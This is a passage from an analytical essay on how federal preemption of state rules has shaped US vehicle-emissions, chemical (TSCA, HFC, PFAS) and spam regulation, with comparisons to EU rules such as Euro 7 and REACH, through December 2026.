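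California's standards might have spread quickly in the 1990s, when northeastern states with their own smog problems were considering them. Carmakers offered to sell cars cleaner than federal law required, throughout the Northeast from model year 1999 and nationwide from 2001. The EPA could not have ordered this, because Congress had barred it from tightening the limits before model year 2004. Most of the northeastern states accepted, but New York, Massachusetts, Vermont and Maine kept California's rules. PIRG's *Tying the Hands of States*, written in about 2004, lists the same four as following California and says New Jersey, Rhode Island and Connecticut had just announced that they would join them.

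Federal law preempts state and local rules outside these two options. *Empowering Local Autonomy and Encouraging Experimentation in Climate Change Governance* (Burger, 2009) describes how New York City and Boston tried to make their taxi fleets switch to hybrids. Federal courts struck down both rules as preempted.

### The bargain of 2009

In July 2002 California passed a law to cut greenhouse gases from cars and light trucks. The Air Resources Board's rules, adopted in 2004, required new vehicles to emit about 30 percent less by model year 2016. Carmakers sued, arguing that a limit on carbon dioxide amounts to a fuel economy rule, which a 1975 federal law forbids states to adopt.

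Although states could choose only between two standards, carmakers had a valid complaint about a patchwork. The rule limited the average emissions of the vehicles a company sold in each state, and the mix of vehicles people buy varies by state. Suppose a company's cars emit 200 grams of carbon dioxide per mile and its pickups 400, and it sells equal numbers of each nationally. Its national average is 300, which is under a limit of 320. In a state where 70 percent of its buyers choose pickups, its average is 340, so it breaks the rule there even though it sells the same models. It would have to ration pickups in that state or raise their price.

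The companies' chances of escaping the rule then shrank. After the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling on greenhouse gases, federal judges in Vermont and California rejected the fuel economy argument. The EPA still refused California a waiver that December, but within days of taking office in January 2009, Barack Obama ordered the agency to reconsider. More than a dozen states were ready to copy California's rule. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, the court rulings, Obama's order and the other states' plans each raised the strictest national rule that carmakers would accept.

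On May 19, 2009, Obama announced a national program that ten carmakers supported. It covered model years 2012 to 2016 and set matching targets for 2016, an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile and 35.5 miles per gallon, which meant an improvement of about 5 percent a year. A 2007 law had required only 35 miles per gallon by 2020. California agreed that any company meeting the federal limits would count as meeting the state's, and the companies agreed to drop their lawsuits. Six weeks later the EPA granted the waiver. California therefore kept its power to set a separate standard but had agreed not to use it for the time being.

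In 2012 the government extended the program to model year 2025. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the new standards again required improvements of about 5 percent a year and would have raised average fuel economy to 46.7 miles per gallon.

The national limits for 2016 were about as strict as California's, though they tightened more gradually in the years before. They were much stricter than the average of state rules, which would have been only halfway between California's rule and no rule even if California and the states that followed it had accounted for half of all sales. Without the program, California would probably have won its waiver and the other half of the country would have had the weaker 2007 law, so the program looks strict by that comparison too.

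The bargain is weak evidence of what carmakers will usually accept. Chrysler was in bankruptcy on the day of the announcement, General Motors filed two weeks later, and both depended on federal loans. Gasoline had reached four dollars a gallon the summer before, so buyers already wanted more efficient cars.

### The split of 2019

The 2012 program called for a review of the targets for model years 2022 to 2025. In January 2017, a week before Obama left office, the EPA decided to keep them. In March the carmakers' main association asked a court to review that decision, then withdrew its case a week later as the new administration prepared to reconsider the targets.

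The Trump administration offered more relief than many companies wanted. In August 2018 it proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level through 2026 and to withdraw California's permission to set its own. California moved to stop accepting compliance with federal standards if they became weaker than the state's. After six model years under a single rule, the industry risked losing it because the federal government was loosening its standards, even though no state had tightened its own.

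In June 2019 seventeen carmakers, including Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volvo, wrote to President Trump asking for a rule that California could support. They told California's governor that they wanted something between the 2012 standards and the freeze. A month later Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW reached their own agreement with California, and Volvo joined the final version. It required improvements of 3.7 percent a year, and companies could meet up to one percentage point of that with credits for selling electric cars.

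The table compounds the yearly rates that Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program gives for each rule, with every rule starting from the same level in model year 2021.

| Rule | Yearly improvement | Total by model year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal standards of 2012, which ran to 2025 | 5% | 18.5% |
| Companies' agreement with California | 3.7% | 17.2% |
| Final federal rule of 2020 | 1.5% | 7.3% |
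| Federal freeze proposed in 2018 | 0% | 0% |

The agreement came close to the old target, one year late. If a company used all the electric-car credits, the other improvements would have come to about 13 percent, still closer to the 2012 standards than to the freeze.

In September 2019 the Trump administration revoked California's waiver and declared that other states could not copy its greenhouse-gas standards. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler went to court on the administration's side. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into the four companies that had already settled with California, and dropped it a few months later.

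Product lines only partly explain the division. General Motors and Fiat Chrysler relied heavily on pickups and sport utility vehicles, but so did Ford, while Toyota sold more hybrids than any other company. The companies may also have guessed differently about who would win. An agreement with California protected a company if the courts or the next president restored the waiver, but put it at a disadvantage if they did not. General Motors left the litigation on November 23, 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, wrote to environmental groups that the company looked forward to working with the new administration on a national standard. Toyota and Fiat Chrysler followed early in 2021. General Motors asked for a national standard both before and after it changed sides, so its disagreement with Ford was not about whether to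 have one.

The 2020 federal rule was weak by all three measures. It was less strict than California's rule and less strict than the average across states, because every state had in effect applied the 2012 standards until then. It was also weaker than doing nothing, which would have left the 2012 standards in force.

### Carmakers defend a strict federal rule

The Biden administration tightened the limits for model years 2023 to 2026 and restored California's waiver in March 2022. When seventeen states challenged the waiver, some carmakers joined the case to defend it.

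In 2023 the EPA proposed limits for later models that would fall to 82 grams of carbon dioxide per mile in 2032. The final rule, issued in March 2024, allowed 85 grams, about half the level for 2026, and tightened more slowly in the early years than the proposal. When Kentucky and 24 other states sued to overturn the rule, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Ford asked the court to let them join the case on the EPA's side. Eighteen months later the Alliance was asking the EPA to loosen the limits.

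The Alliance for Automotive Innovation attributes the change to intervening events. The EPA had expected companies to comply mainly by selling many more electric cars, but in 2025 Congress repealed the tax credits that made those cars cheaper, and forecasts of their sales fell. Since 2016, carmakers that sell a full range of vehicles had on average missed the yearly standards and made up the difference with saved or purchased emissions credits. The point about cost is fair, because a limit of 85 grams is harder to meet without subsidies. But the government had also changed, and a company gains less from supporting a strict rule once the officials who wrote it have left.

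California's rules had meanwhile become much stricter than the federal ones. In August 2022 the Air Resources Board adopted Advanced Clean Cars II, which would end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The EPA granted a waiver for it in December 2024, when the states that had opted in made up about 30 percent of the American car market. The two standards now differed on whether a company could sell new gasoline-only cars at all, and the association opposed California's rule even while defending the federal one.

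### Congress cancels the waivers

The administration that took office in January 2025 used a new method to remove California's rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by a simple majority, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one afterward. In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three waivers, for Advanced Clean Cars II and for two sets of truck standards. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, concluded that the act did not apply because a waiver is not a rule. The Senate's parliamentarian agreed, but the Senate went ahead anyway.

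The House passed the resolution against Advanced Clean Cars II by 246 votes to 164, and the Senate by 51 to 44. President Trump signed all three resolutions on June 12, 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). Toyota, General Motors and other companies had lobbied for relief from California's rules, according to Shepardson's *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (2026). Barczewski, Kynett and Peterson's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) describes a House bill that would go further, abolishing the waiver and voiding those California already holds.

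The repeal also undid an agreement between California and the makers of heavy trucks. In July 2023 their trade association had promised to meet the state's sales targets for zero-emission trucks, and in return California aligned its limits on nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, with the federal ones. Two months after Congress cancelled the waivers that had let California impose the targets, Daimler Truck, Volvo, PACCAR and International Motors sued to escape the promise. A federal judge temporarily barred California from enforcing it.

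### The repeal of the federal limits

Removing California's rules would have left one national standard, the EPA's limits for 2027 and later, but the association wanted looser limits. In *Testimony Before EPA*, given in August 2025, its representative Hartrick (2025) asked for "reasonable, achievable standards" and expressed concern about uncertainty while courts considered a full repeal. A month later, the association suggested temporary limits based on those of a recent model year in a written filing.

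Tesla broke with the rest of the industry and opposed the repeal. The Washington Examiner's *Tesla opposes EPA proposal to rescind endangerment finding on greenhouse gases* quotes the company's argument that the existing policy had given it a "stable regulatory platform" for investment. Tesla also had a financial interest in strict rules, because it makes only electric cars and sells its surplus credits to competitors that miss their targets.

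In February 2026 the EPA repealed all its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles. A group of young plaintiffs asked for the limits to be restored while the case continued, though most of the states and environmental groups challenging the repeal did not. The association filed a brief opposing the request. Guillén reports that it warned of "disastrous consequences" and said companies might have to restrict sales of cars with combustion engines. That warning is plausible for a sudden return to the old limits, which companies had stopped planning for, but it does not apply to a looser standard with time to prepare, which the association itself had requested.

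The fuel economy standard remains as a national rule, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the Transportation Department that sets it, lowered it in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026). Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, welcomed the change, according to the Associated Press' *Trump admin lowers fuel economy standards. Detroit automakers welcome change* (2026). The rule also loosens the standards for model years 2022 to 2026. Planning certainty was the reason the association gave the court for defending the rule, but this part of the change cannot help companies plan, because they had already sold most of those cars.

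Even the lower figure overstates how much the standard demands, because in 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing it to zero. A later Congress could restore the fine.

### The position in December 2026

In June 2026 the EPA tried to repeat the previous year's success by sending Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009. According to DieselNet's *US EPA sends four California waivers to Congress for potential repeal*, the agency argued that the waivers affect the whole country and that earlier administrations should have submitted them for review. They include the waivers that allowed California's first greenhouse-gas standards and the rules that followed in 2013. If Congress cancelled them, almost nothing would limit greenhouse gases from cars in California or the states that copy its rules.

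On September 2 federal judge Beryl Howell blocked the move, accusing the EPA of "Orwellian doublethink" for telling Congress the waivers were rules while ignoring the consequences of that label. The administration appealed. In November Senate Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the ruling, but by then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote under its own procedures, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026).

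| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal greenhouse-gas limits | The EPA repealed them in February 2026. Jones (2026), in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, described the states' challenge as still pending in late November. |
| Federal fuel economy standard | The carmakers' association is defending the September 2026 cut in court. |
| California's end to gasoline-only sales by 2035 | Congress cancelled the waiver in 2025. The states' lawsuit is pending, and California lets companies follow its older standards in the meantime. |
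| California's older greenhouse-gas and electric-car standards | The waivers survive while the appeal continues. The Justice Department sued in March 2026 to end the standards on other grounds. |
| Federal smog limits due in model year 2027 | The EPA proposed in May 2026 to delay them to 2029. The association had asked for changes to make them cheaper. |

Carmakers thus still face two standards, and California's older one is now much stricter than the federal one. The federal standard is also weaker than the average of the rules in force before 2025. It is weaker, too, than what would have applied without federal action, though this comparison is a little less clear because the states might not have kept to Advanced Clean Cars II. Maryland and Vermont had put off enforcing it by the spring of 2025, before Congress voted. But without the repeals, the EPA's own limits would have remained in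 some form, and even the temporary limits that the association proposed would have been stricter than none.

### Euro 7

The European Union sets common exhaust limits for cars, and member states can't make them stricter or looser. The EU has tightened these limits in numbered stages. Euro 6, which took effect for new car types in 2014, allows diesel cars to emit up to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer and gasoline cars up to 60.

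In November 2022 the European Commission proposed Euro 7, which would have held diesel cars to the 60-milligram limit and lowered some other limits. It would also have tested cars on the road under more conditions, such as short trips and hot weather, in which many emit more than in standard tests. The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association replied that the money needed to comply would be better spent on electric cars, since the EU was about to require all new cars to be emission-free from 2035. A study it commissioned put the extra cost at about €2,000 per car or van, at least four times the Commission's estimate. Eight governments, including those of France, Italy and Poland, also opposed the new exhaust limits.

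The regulation the EU adopted in 2024 left the Euro 6 exhaust limits and test conditions for cars and vans largely unchanged, but set stricter exhaust limits for trucks and buses. It also extends the particle count to smaller soot particles, limits brake dust and sets minimum lifetimes for electric-car batteries. The regulation set November 29, 2026, as the compliance date for new types of car.

For cars, the benchmarks give a different result in the EU than in America. No member country could set a stricter limit for new cars than Euro 6, so the strictest existing rule and the average rule were the same, and Euro 7 is slightly stricter than both. Euro 7 looks weak only compared with the Commission's proposal. Without a common rule, some countries might have gone further, as Germany did with its power plants, but eight governments had just refused to.

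European carmakers did not face the threat that made American carmakers bargain in 1967 and 2009. Cities can keep old diesels out of their centers, but no national government could set its own limit for new cars and invite others to copy it. The manufacturers already had a uniform rule, so the Commission could not offer them one in exchange for stricter limits. However, earlier EU standards had cut the limits sharply under the same constraint, and in 2023 governments had a new reason for caution, the cost of switching to electric cars.

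## Case history: chemicals

Congress passed a law regulating chemicals in 1976, but it led to so few limits that states wrote their own. Chemical companies eventually asked Congress for a stronger law.

### The 1976 law

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) let the EPA restrict or ban an industrial chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Other laws covered food, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before it began making a new chemical, but it did not have to test the chemical first. About 62,000 older chemicals could stay on the market unless the EPA acted against them.

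The EPA rarely managed to act. Before ordering tests on an older chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to do without the tests. Before restricting one, it had to weigh the harm against the cost to industry and choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most products containing asbestos, a fibrous mineral that causes cancer. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not properly considered cheaper options. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* attributes the agency's later reluctance to restrict chemicals to that ruling, *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals under the act and had required companies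 to test fewer than 200.

States had plenty of room to act instead. Before 2016, the U.S. Code's *§ 2617. Preemption* let them regulate any chemical that the EPA had not. Even after the EPA restricted a chemical, a state could ban its use altogether, except in making other chemicals. In 1986 California's voters approved Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. California banned two flame retardants in 2003, and in 2009 Minnesota became the first state to ban baby bottles containing bisphenol A (BPA), a plastics ingredient that can mimic a hormone. By the time Congress took up reform, the Congressional Research Service was reporting a growing number of state restrictions and very few federal ones.

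### Why chemical companies asked for a new law

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, had little reason to object to the EPA's record. But because the agency had restricted almost no chemicals, it had also preempted almost no state rules. In August 2009 the council published principles for a new law, and in 2013 it endorsed a bipartisan Senate bill. It was worried about state bans and about retailers, some of which had begun refusing products that contained chemicals on their own lists. A federal finding that a chemical was safe might reassure retailers, but only if the public trusted the agency.

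A uniform ban can cost manufacturers little if they have already stopped using the chemical, as they had with BPA in baby bottles. In 2011 the council asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop allowing BPA in the bottles, while maintaining that it was safe. The council said that confusion about the bottles had become a distraction for consumers, legislators and state regulators. The agency granted the request in 2012.

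Meanwhile, the European Union had adopted REACH, a regulation in force since June 2007. It requires a company that makes or imports at least a metric ton of a chemical a year to register it and supply data on its hazards. Larger amounts require more data, and companies may not sell a chemical in the EU without the required registration. Regulators can also restrict a chemical or require companies to get permission to use it. American producers have to register through an importer or representative in the EU. By 2018, the last deadline for chemicals already on the market, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

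The council and the US government both lobbied against REACH while the EU was drafting it. Once it was in force, exporters had paid for much of the data that a stricter American law might demand, so by the logic of the California effect they had less reason to resist one. That probably softened the industry's opposition to testing, but it does not explain the bill the council wanted. The council never asked for an American version of REACH, which requires data on every chemical above a certain weight. Its 2009 principles called instead for the EPA to concentrate on the chemicals most likely to harm people. The growth of state bans explains more of what the council wanted, because limits on state power were among its main demands.

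### The preemption clause of 2016

President Obama signed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act in June 2016. It requires the EPA to choose high-priority chemicals from those already in use, evaluate their risks and restrict any that present an unreasonable risk. Its preemption clause limits state rules one chemical at a time, as the EPA takes each chemical through this process.

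States may keep enforcing restrictions on a specific chemical that they adopted before April 22, 2016. They may also take new action under any state law that was in force on August 31, 2003. This second exemption protects California's Proposition 65.

The first limit on newer state laws comes when the EPA publishes the scope of a risk evaluation, which lists the hazards, exposures and uses the agency will study. From that day, no state may adopt a new restriction on the chemical within that scope. This pause ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or when its deadline passes, whichever comes first, so the agency cannot prolong it by working slowly. The EPA has three years for an evaluation, with a possible extension of six months, and must publish the scope in the first six months. A pause therefore usually lasts two and a half to three years. State restrictions adopted before the scope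 was published stay in force during the pause.

A final federal decision goes further. If the EPA restricts the chemical, state restrictions dating from after April 2016 lapse when the federal rule takes effect. They also lapse if the EPA formally finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, which amounts to null preemption for a single chemical. Nash's objection is weaker here because the EPA has to study the chemical before it can block the states, but a state that weighs the same risk differently still loses its rule.

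Suppose the EPA designates a solvent as high priority in January 2027, publishes the scope of its risk evaluation that July and finishes the evaluation in January 2030. A rule restricting the solvent then takes effect in January 2032. The table assumes that each state ban covers the same uses and risks as the federal rule.

| Year a state bans the solvent | What happens to the ban |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The state can enforce it indefinitely. |
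| 2025 | The state can enforce it until January 2032. |
| 2028 | The state cannot adopt it without a waiver. |
| 2031 | The state can adopt it, but loses it in January 2032. |

If the EPA had instead found no unreasonable risk in January 2030, the 2025 ban would have ended then.

Preemption covers only the uses and risks that the EPA considered. States may still copy a federal requirement exactly, require reports that the EPA does not, act under other federal laws and, within limits, regulate air, water and waste. People can also sue under state law over injuries.

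A state can seek one of two waivers. During a pause, the EPA must grant one if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce or cause a violation of federal law. The EPA must also grant one if the state enacted or proposed its restriction before the agency published the scope of its evaluation, and no more than 18 months after the agency began prioritizing the chemical. If the EPA does not answer within 110 days, the state gets the waiver automatically and keeps it until the EPA publishes the evaluation.

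After a final decision, a waiver is harder to get. The EPA may grant one if it finds compelling conditions, no undue burden on commerce, no conflict with federal law and good scientific support. It has 180 days to decide, and missing that deadline does not count as approval. Any state can apply, but it has to make the case for a waiver, whereas under the vehicle laws the EPA has to justify refusing California.

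### Who bargained for what

The 2013 Senate bill would have blocked new state restrictions on a chemical soon after the EPA assigned it a priority, even if the EPA had only labeled it low priority. Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, objected that this would cripple the state's ability to protect its residents. The Environmental Defense Fund worked with the sponsors to improve the bill, while many other environmental groups opposed it. In March 2015, Hearst Newspapers reported that the file properties of a draft listed the American Chemistry Council as its origin. The office of Senator Tom Udall, a sponsor, replied that it had written the draft and that someone at the council had probably saved a copy and sent it back.

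The bill that the House passed in 2015 had no pause, but the Senate's did. In January 2016 the attorneys general of a dozen states, including California, Massachusetts, New York and Washington, urged Congress to drop the pause because it would leave a chemical with neither state nor federal controls while the EPA was still studying it. The final law kept the pause, but the states gained the cutoff date, the early waivers and an end to the pause if the EPA missed its deadline. A low-priority designation no longer blocked the states. The pause covers only chemicals formally designated as high priority, so it did not apply to the first ten that the EPA reviewed.

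Health and environmental groups got a stricter federal law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026), a staff memo, lists the main changes. The EPA must now review existing chemicals systematically, may not consider cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, and must issue a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale. Industry pays fees toward the work. Congress also dropped the "least burdensome" test that had undone the asbestos ban. The House passed the final version by 403 votes to 12 and the Senate by voice vote, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The Foundation Is Set* (2026).

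As with nutrition labels, industry accepted a stricter federal law in return for a ceiling on state rules. But the ceiling covered only chemicals on which the EPA had finished its work, so a company that wanted relief from state bans now needed the agency to move quickly.

### What the EPA has restricted since

The EPA issued limits on five long-lasting chemicals in January 2021, under a section of the act that did not require full evaluations. In 2024 it completed broad rules for five of its first ten priority chemicals. It banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, all uses of the solvent trichloroethylene and most uses of methylene chloride, which is found in paint strippers, with phase-out periods for some uses. It also restricted two other solvents. The agency did more to restrict chemicals that year than in the previous forty, but companies have challenged the rules. Two of the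 cases are before the appeals court that threw out the 1989 asbestos ban, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, which thinks the decisions may greatly affect the EPA's power to restrict chemicals.

The 2024 rules are strict by two of the earlier measures, since most states had no ban on these chemicals and the EPA would have had great difficulty writing one without the 2016 act. Compared with the strictest state rule, Minnesota's 2020 ban on most industrial use of trichloroethylene, the federal rule covers more uses but lets some of them continue for longer.

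In *Protect the Toxic Substances Control Act from the Chemical Lobby*, the environmental group Clean Water Action credits the act with the bans on trichloroethylene and methylene chloride and with upholding states' right to pass stronger laws. For chemicals added to state law after April 2016, that right lasts only until the EPA reaches a final decision.

### Refrigerant gases: strict rules without a full ceiling

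Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) cool air conditioners and refrigerators. They replaced gases that damage the ozone layer, but many HFCs trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By the 2010s Honeywell and Chemours were selling patented substitutes that trap far less heat.

In 2015 the EPA barred HFCs from uses such as car air conditioning. Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, which made the restricted gases, sued. Honeywell and Chemours joined the case on the EPA's side. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the agency could not force companies that had already switched to HFCs to switch again. California then wrote the limits into state law, and other states followed.

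Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020. Its Senate sponsors were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where companies make refrigerants, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. The act cuts the production and import of HFCs in steps from a baseline of about 300 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and the EPA issues tradable allowances for what remains.

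| Years | Share of baseline allowed | Approximate amount (million metric tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 90% | 270 |
| 2024–2028 | 60% | 180 |
| 2029–2033 | 30% | 90 |
| 2034–2035 | 20% | 60 |
| 2036 onward | 15% | 45 |

John Barrasso, the Republican chairman of the Senate environment committee, had objected to an earlier version that left state rules alone. The compromise bars states for five years from restricting HFCs in six uses, including asthma inhalers, chipmaking and essential military equipment. The EPA can extend that period by up to five more years. For every other use, states can still set stricter rules than the federal law.

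Such a law suited Honeywell and Chemours because, like other firms that can comply more cheaply than their rivals, they gained from the restriction. Even a state that moved faster than Congress helped them by enlarging the market for their substitutes. Air conditioner makers had more reason to want common dates, and the act let the EPA set deadlines for each type of equipment. In 2025 the agency proposed postponing several of these deadlines, but only Congress can change the schedule in the table.

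### State bans on "forever chemicals"

Some of the new refrigerants belong to the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a group of chemicals that many states now want to remove from products. PFAS resist water, grease and heat, and they break down so slowly that people call them forever chemicals. Some harm the immune system or cause cancer. Many states count any chemical with a fully fluorinated carbon atom as PFAS. Bloomberg Law's *Industries Answer Trump’s Call for State PFAS Laws Causing Harm* (2025) cites an analysis that puts more than 350,000 compounds under such broad definitions. An industry coalition counts roughly 800 in commercial use.

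By October 2025 at least twenty states had banned PFAS from some products, such as food packaging, cosmetics, furniture and firefighting foam. According to LexisNexis (2026), legislatures in 39 states considered more than 300 bills on PFAS in 2025 and enacted 32. Maine, Minnesota and New Mexico have the broadest laws, which cover nearly all products. Minnesota's ban began in January 2025 with cookware and ten other categories and will extend to most other products from 2032, except for uses the state decides are currently unavoidable.

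Makers of nonstick pans sued Minnesota over its PFAS ban, saying in their complaint that they would have to leave the state or "treat Minnesota's regulation as the national standard" (Star Tribune, *Cookware association sues Minnesota over PFAS ban, calling it unconstitutional*). Minnesota has less than 2 percent of the country's population, so most companies would probably rather leave, or sell different pans there, than change every pan they make. A federal court dismissed the case in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Dismisses Cookware Group's Case Against Minnesota PFAS Law*, 2025). Two months later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned PFAS from cookware in a market seven times the size of Minnesota's.

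Trade associations also took their complaints to the Trump administration, which asked in August 2025 which state laws burdened the national economy. The request drew more than 200 responses, according to Bloomberg Law. The Toy Association's policy chief, Kathrin Belliveau, said that a company selling through Amazon cannot control which state a toy ends up in, so it cannot design toys state by state. Kevin Fay, who directs the coalition of PFAS producers and users, said "We don't need 50 reporting programs" and asked for a single federal system.

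A common reporting form or test method would save companies money without putting more PFAS into products. Some of the other requests would have made the rules less strict. Fay also wanted the government to focus on the riskiest PFAS in use, and several groups wanted a federal rule on PFAS in products that would override the states' rules. If such a rule covered only the riskiest compounds, Maine and Minnesota would have to allow the rest again.

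The 2016 act creates a difficulty for the industry because it preempts state rules only where the EPA has acted. SEMI, which represents suppliers to chipmakers, told the administration that overriding state PFAS rules would take either a change in the statute or a decision by the EPA. The act requires the agency to have at least twenty evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way. If it evaluated twenty PFAS at a time and spent three years on each group, it would need 120 years for all 800. The EPA may evaluate similar chemicals together, which would be much faster, but a finding for a whole category would be harder to defend in court.

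Congress is considering bills that would regulate PFAS nationally, but not in the way industry asked. Arnold & Porter's *Congress Considers Broad PFAS Legislation Targeting Nonessential Uses and Environmental Releases* (2026) describes proposals by Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Betty McCollum to phase out nonessential uses. Finishing and Coating's article of the same title notes that the proposals would not expressly override stricter state laws. Companies would therefore face strict federal rules and still have to deal with differing state ones. A common reporting system has also been delayed. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to stop another delay to the federal PFAS reporting rule (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

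### Attempts to rewrite the 2016 law

In January 2026 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft that would amend much of the act. *House Releases Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize TSCA* (Bergeson and Schmit, 2026) reports that the draft would change the EPA's basic duty from eliminating an unreasonable risk to minimizing it as far as reasonably feasible. The agency would also consider only uses and exposures that were "more likely than not."

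The draft leaves the preemption clause untouched. EWG, an environmental advocacy group, argues in *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026) that the draft would still weaken state laws, because weaker federal decisions would displace them. EWG's example is formaldehyde, a carcinogen that New York bans from children's products. In January 2025 the EPA found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk in furnishings and textiles, but that December it nearly doubled the amount it considers safe to inhale. If the EPA later finds the risk acceptable or issues a lenient rule, New York's ban could end.

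EWG's argument is right for the uses that the EPA does study, because a lower standard for a federal decision would not reduce that decision's power to preempt state law. The argument is weaker where the draft narrows what the EPA studies, because preemption reaches only the uses and exposures covered by the federal action. If the agency ignored the chance of firefighting foam escaping into groundwater, one of EWG's examples, a state could argue that its ban addresses an exposure the agency left out. Courts would have to decide how narrowly to define the uses and exposures that a federal action covers.

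The American Chemistry Council complains mostly about delay, and preemption does not seem to be its first concern in these bills. It counts more than 444 new chemicals awaiting review, about 92 percent of them past the 90-day deadline. Its slogan is "Improve, not reopen." It also welcomed a Senate draft that deals mainly with new chemicals. The council may be content with the existing preemption clause because a faster and more lenient EPA would make that clause more useful to industry, though delay also costs companies money while they wait to sell new products.

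Amending TSCA no longer has the broad support it had in 2016. Borst (2026), in *Hearing shows partisan divide over TSCA reforms*, reported that House Democrats on the subcommittee overwhelmingly opposed the draft, and Safer States' *State authority under threat* (2026) counts nearly 350 state legislators who urged Congress to preserve state authority over chemicals. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, explains that with elections approaching, Congress put off amending the act and extended the EPA's power to collect fees only until December 11, 2026. Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes.

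### PFAS and the revision of REACH

Any EU member can seek a stricter common rule by proposing a restriction under REACH. In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, which takes part in REACH from outside the EU, proposed one covering more than 10,000 PFAS. It would ban most uses after transition periods of different lengths. France and Denmark have also passed national bans. France's covers cosmetics, ski wax and most clothing from January 2026, and Denmark's covers clothing and shoes from July 2026.

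REACH stops EU member states from restricting a chemical on points it already harmonizes, but leaves them some freedom to act where no EU restriction exists. National bans can therefore put the same pressure on companies as Minnesota's, and a company selling across Europe may come to prefer a common restriction with exemptions it finds acceptable. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs REACH, planned for its committees to finish their opinions on the proposal in 2026. The Commission and the member governments then decide.

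The revision of REACH itself has moved more slowly. In 2020 the European Commission announced plans to require more data on chemicals made in small amounts and to restrict the most harmful ones in consumer products more quickly. It missed its 2022 target for proposing a law, then several later targets. Meanwhile, chemical producers, facing high energy prices, pressed for simpler rules. In September 2025 the Commission's own review board rejected the study of costs and benefits meant to support the proposal.

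## Case history: privacy

In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed two laws, twelve days apart, that limited how far states could regulate companies' use of personal information. One covered credit reports and the other covered unsolicited commercial email. Consumers gained far more from the credit law.

### The spam law of 2003

By 2003 more than thirty states had laws on spam. California enacted one of the strictest that September, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. The federal CAN-SPAM Act took effect the same day and overrode most of it.

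| Clause | California's law | CAN-SPAM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A sender needed the recipient's consent or an existing business relationship. | A sender could email anyone who had not asked it to stop. |
| Stopping further mail | Existing customers could opt out. | Every message needed a working way to opt out, and the sender had ten business days to comply. |
| Deception | Forged sender details and misleading subject lines were illegal. | The same, and an advertisement also had to identify itself and give a postal address. |
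| Who could sue | Recipients, internet providers and the state attorney general | Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers, but not recipients |
| Damages | $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per incident | Up to $250 per message in a state's suit, usually capped at $2 million, and less in an internet provider's |

Someone who received 100 unwanted advertisements from one company could have claimed $100,000 under California's law and nothing under the federal one. The federal act was tougher on fraud, with prison terms of up to five years. It also let states keep their own bans on false or deceptive email, so Californians can still sue over forged sender details. But it overrode California's consent rule, which would have cost honest advertisers the most.

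The federal act was much weaker than California's law but probably no weaker than the average state's, since most states either allowed unsolicited email under certain conditions or had no law at all. It looks weakest compared with what would have happened without it, because a careful advertiser would then have needed consent from nearly everyone. Congress noted in the act that an email address does not reveal where its owner lives, so the advertiser could not have applied California's rule only to Californians. Like the manufacturer with the $700 million version cost in the earlier example, it could gain from a federal ceiling only if the ceiling was laxer than California's rule. Advertisers had a real complaint that states required different labels in the subject line, but a national label combined with California's consent rule would have solved that problem. The European Union had chosen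 consent in a 2002 directive.

Congress also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to plan a national do-not-email list, like the one for telephone sales. In June 2004 the commission advised against it, because spammers could use the list to find working addresses.

### Credit reports

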